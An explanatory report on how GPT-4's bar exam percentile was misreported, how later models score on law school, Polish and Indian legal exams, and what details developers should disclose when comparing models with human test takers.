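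Tech Brew reported that Martínez had replicated "the 297 multiple-choice score", but 297 is the total for the whole exam, and the score he replicated was 158. The website LLM Stats has a *Uniform Bar Exam* leaderboard that lists only GPT-4, with a score of 0.900. That figure is the disputed percentile, mistakenly entered as a score. GPT-4's 298 out of 400 would be 0.745.

Other writers went from questioning GPT-4's rank to questioning whether it passed. Fast Company Middle East ran the headline *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) wrote in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* that the pass itself depended heavily on how the answers were scored and scaled. Martínez, by contrast, had written that the essay scores would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to threaten the pass.

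*Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam*, by Barros, Moore and Barros-King, makes a subtler error about the February chart. It states as fact that Katz's team compared GPT-4 with February candidates in Illinois, which Martínez only inferred.

Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, accurately told New York lawyers that GPT-4 was near the 60th percentile of first-time takers, and near the 40th on essays. Martínez gave two conflicting figures for GPT-4's percentile among people who passed the exam. Barros and colleagues repeated the 48th percentile, and Fernandes and colleagues repeated the 45th.

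### Later models on legal exams

Martínez's percentiles apply only to GPT-4, a model from early 2023. They are hard to update because almost no one seems to have tested a newer model on the whole UBE with graded essays. The best evidence on newer models comes from law school exams and written legal exams in other countries.

At the University of Maryland's law school, Andrew Blair-Stanek, Donald Tobin and colleagues have given their own final exams to three OpenAI models and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. The grades below come from The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025) and TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026):

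| Model | Exams | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Three semesters before spring 2025 | Between B+ and D |
| o3 | Spring 2025 | Three A+, one A, one A−, two B+, one B |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Two A+, five A or A−, one B+ |

o3 did much better than GPT-4-turbo on written work, where Martínez had found GPT-4 weakest. The Maryland professors see a possible plateau after that, and call GPT-5.5's results "far short of superhuman". They also warn that the sample is small. One of o3's lowest grades reflected a human error, and another came from an administrative law exam on which o3 lacked the information that the Supreme Court had overruled a central precedent. A law school curve also makes further progress hard to detect, because a model that already gets mostly As has little room to rise.

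In August 2024, Barros and colleagues gave GPT-4 bar exam questions and a property law final from Stetson University. It handled the bar questions fairly well and did badly on the final. They suggest that GPT-4 did so much better on the bar exam than in law school because bar questions usually point to the legal issue, while many law school questions only tell a story and ask the student to find the issues.

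Barros and colleagues give the example of a landowner who sells a plot and tries, in the deed, to reserve a right of way for a neighbor. Most US states do not allow a seller to reserve such a right for a third person. When asked to discuss the legal issues, GPT-4 produced a general list about rights of way and missed this rule. It missed the rule again when asked whether this right of way was valid. GPT-4 explained the rule only when the question named it, and even then it applied an exception that did not fit and reached the wrong answer. If Barros and colleagues are right, even a correct bar exam percentile would have overstated GPT-4's ability as a lawyer, since clients rarely name the rule that decides their case. In their preliminary tests a year later, GPT-5 did well on some of the tasks that GPT-4 had failed.

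Outside the US, models tested in 2025 still did much better on multiple-choice questions than on written papers. Karp and colleagues entered GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik in the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice test, but the official examining committee failed all three on the written part, which was to draft a judgment.

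*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for India. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average of past top scorers on four multiple-choice exams, including by 25 points on the exam for senior judges in Delhi. The written test used three papers from the exam for lawyers who want to file cases in India's Supreme Court. Five graders each marked Gemini's answers and human answers, and all five gave the human answers the higher total, by 9 to 50 points out of 300. With only one grader, the result could have been anything from almost a tie to a large human lead.

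These models are now more than a year old, and a newer comparison favors AI. Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School and colleagues had 16 law professors write and answer questions that contract law students might ask, then judge answers without knowing who or what had written them. According to Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026), the professors preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as potentially harmful to a student's learning, against 12% of their colleagues' answers. The researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so length alone does not explain the preference.

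The comparison group matters here too. The headline is true of the typical professor, but the AI systems did only about as well as the best professor in the study. Answering students' questions is also a different job from advising a client.

### Why a wrong percentile matters

One of the two reasons Martínez gave for caring about an inaccurate percentile is practical. People who overrate a model may rely on it for work it cannot do, and his examples were judges who misapply the law, lawyers who commit malpractice, and people who represent themselves badly in court. He called these outcomes plausible but gave no evidence that the 90th-percentile claim had caused any of them.

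The other reason is AI safety. Governments, companies and the public base their precautions partly on what developers report about their models. Martínez argued that careful measurement helps them spot real warning signs, whereas careless measurement creates "a false sense of alarm or security". An exaggerated result can lead them to prepare for abilities a model lacks, or to trust it with too much. If a result is too low, they may be unprepared for what the model can do.

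This is an argument by analogy, since nobody sets safety rules by a bar exam score. It has some force because developers also report on dangerous capabilities, and those results are much harder for outsiders to check than a bar exam score. Reassurance can also go out of date quickly. Martínez wrote that his findings might give lawyers "at least a mild temporary sense of relief", because most lawyers wrote better essays than GPT-4, but about a year after the journal published his paper, o3 was earning A+ grades at Maryland.

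### What a developer should report

Most of the trouble with GPT-4's percentile came from missing information that would have taken OpenAI and its collaborators a few lines to supply:

| What to report | What happened with GPT-4's bar exam result |
|---|---|
| The comparison group | OpenAI wrote only "test takers", though 298 was at about the 90th percentile in February 2023 and the 66th in July |
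| The source of the distribution | OpenAI cited none, so Martínez had to infer it |
| Scores for each part | OpenAI gave one total, which hid a gap between the 79th percentile of first-time takers on multiple choice and the 42nd on essays |
| Who graded, and how | Two of the researchers graded the essays and reported no official scoring guide |
| The range across prompts | Martínez got between 70.9% and 79.5% on the MBE, depending on the prompt |
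| The graders' interests | Two of the four researchers worked for a company that sold a product based on GPT-4 |
| Corrections | OpenAI's product page still had the original claim in June 2026 |

OpenAI's collaborators, Katz and colleagues, were open about their scores, and OpenAI published the total score next to the percentile. Nobody could have redone the ranking without that total. The bar exam figure needed a footnote like the one OpenAI added in the same results table for two high-school mathematics contests from 2022, which said that the human percentiles were not yet published and that OpenAI's figures were extrapolated, with "wide uncertainty".

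The disclosure of interests was partial. The journal paper lists Casetext as an affiliation, but its account of the grading identifies the two graders only by profession, so a reader of that account cannot tell whether one of them worked for Casetext.

An essay's grade can depend heavily on who grades it. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, cites a 1968 experiment in which 17 law professors in the US, working without a scoring guide, each marked the same set of essays. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, while the average across all 17 reached 0.96. Two graders who settle on a joint grade, as GPT-4's did, are more reliable than one but much less reliable than a panel of 17.

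Developers increasingly use a language model as the grader, which adds another risk. In the Polish exam, a model that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the committee gave them between 8 and 37. Nagl also found that few evaluations of automatic graders report how well their human graders agree with one another. When they do, the comparison often favors the model, because researchers compare it with the average or majority view of several people but compare each person with another individual. An average varies less than one person's grade, so it is easier to match.

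### Standards and later practice

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, also covers comparisons between models and people. Under the standard, developers who make such comparisons should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. They should also describe the test conditions, such as the resources participants could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. If they have no human comparison, they should explain why and offer another reference point.

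Two of these rules would have improved the reporting of GPT-4's bar exam result. The rule on differences would have required OpenAI to disclose that the researchers split the essay questions into parts. The rule on resources would have covered Martínez's point that people take the bar exam without books. But the standard is written for developers that recruit their own participants, and OpenAI used past exam results instead. A developer that does this should name the sitting, the state and the share of repeat takers.

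Companies had not fully adopted such rules by 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models from that spring against the standard and found "noticeable differences". It also suggested that developers could fix many of the gaps simply by copying one another's best practice. This is a small sample from one field, but results in that field are directly relevant to safety precautions.

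Some evaluators avoid the problem by not ranking models against people. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new language model, measures accuracy on 608 MBE questions. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a ranking of models on a large set of legal reasoning tasks, also reports accuracy. On 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 88.56%, and the next two models were within 0.3 points of it. Accuracy figures cannot mislead readers about a comparison group, but readers cannot tell how good a score is unless the developer adds a human reference point, such as the 68% that recent candidates average on the MBE.

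Anyone who claims a bar exam percentile in future will have to say which bar exam they mean. In July 2026, ten jurisdictions gave the new NextGen exam while 44 still used the old one, according to The Bar Examiner. On the old exam, the average MBE score fell to 140.7 from 142.4 a year earlier, so the same score would have ranked slightly higher than in 2025. The new exam should make written answers easier to compare. Nagl reports that two graders will mark each answer independently, with a procedure for settling disagreements, and that the bar exam is moving towards fixed criteria and away from grading candidates against one another. Graders could then give a model's essays a meaningful grade without comparing them with human answers, though a percentile would still depend on who else took the exam.
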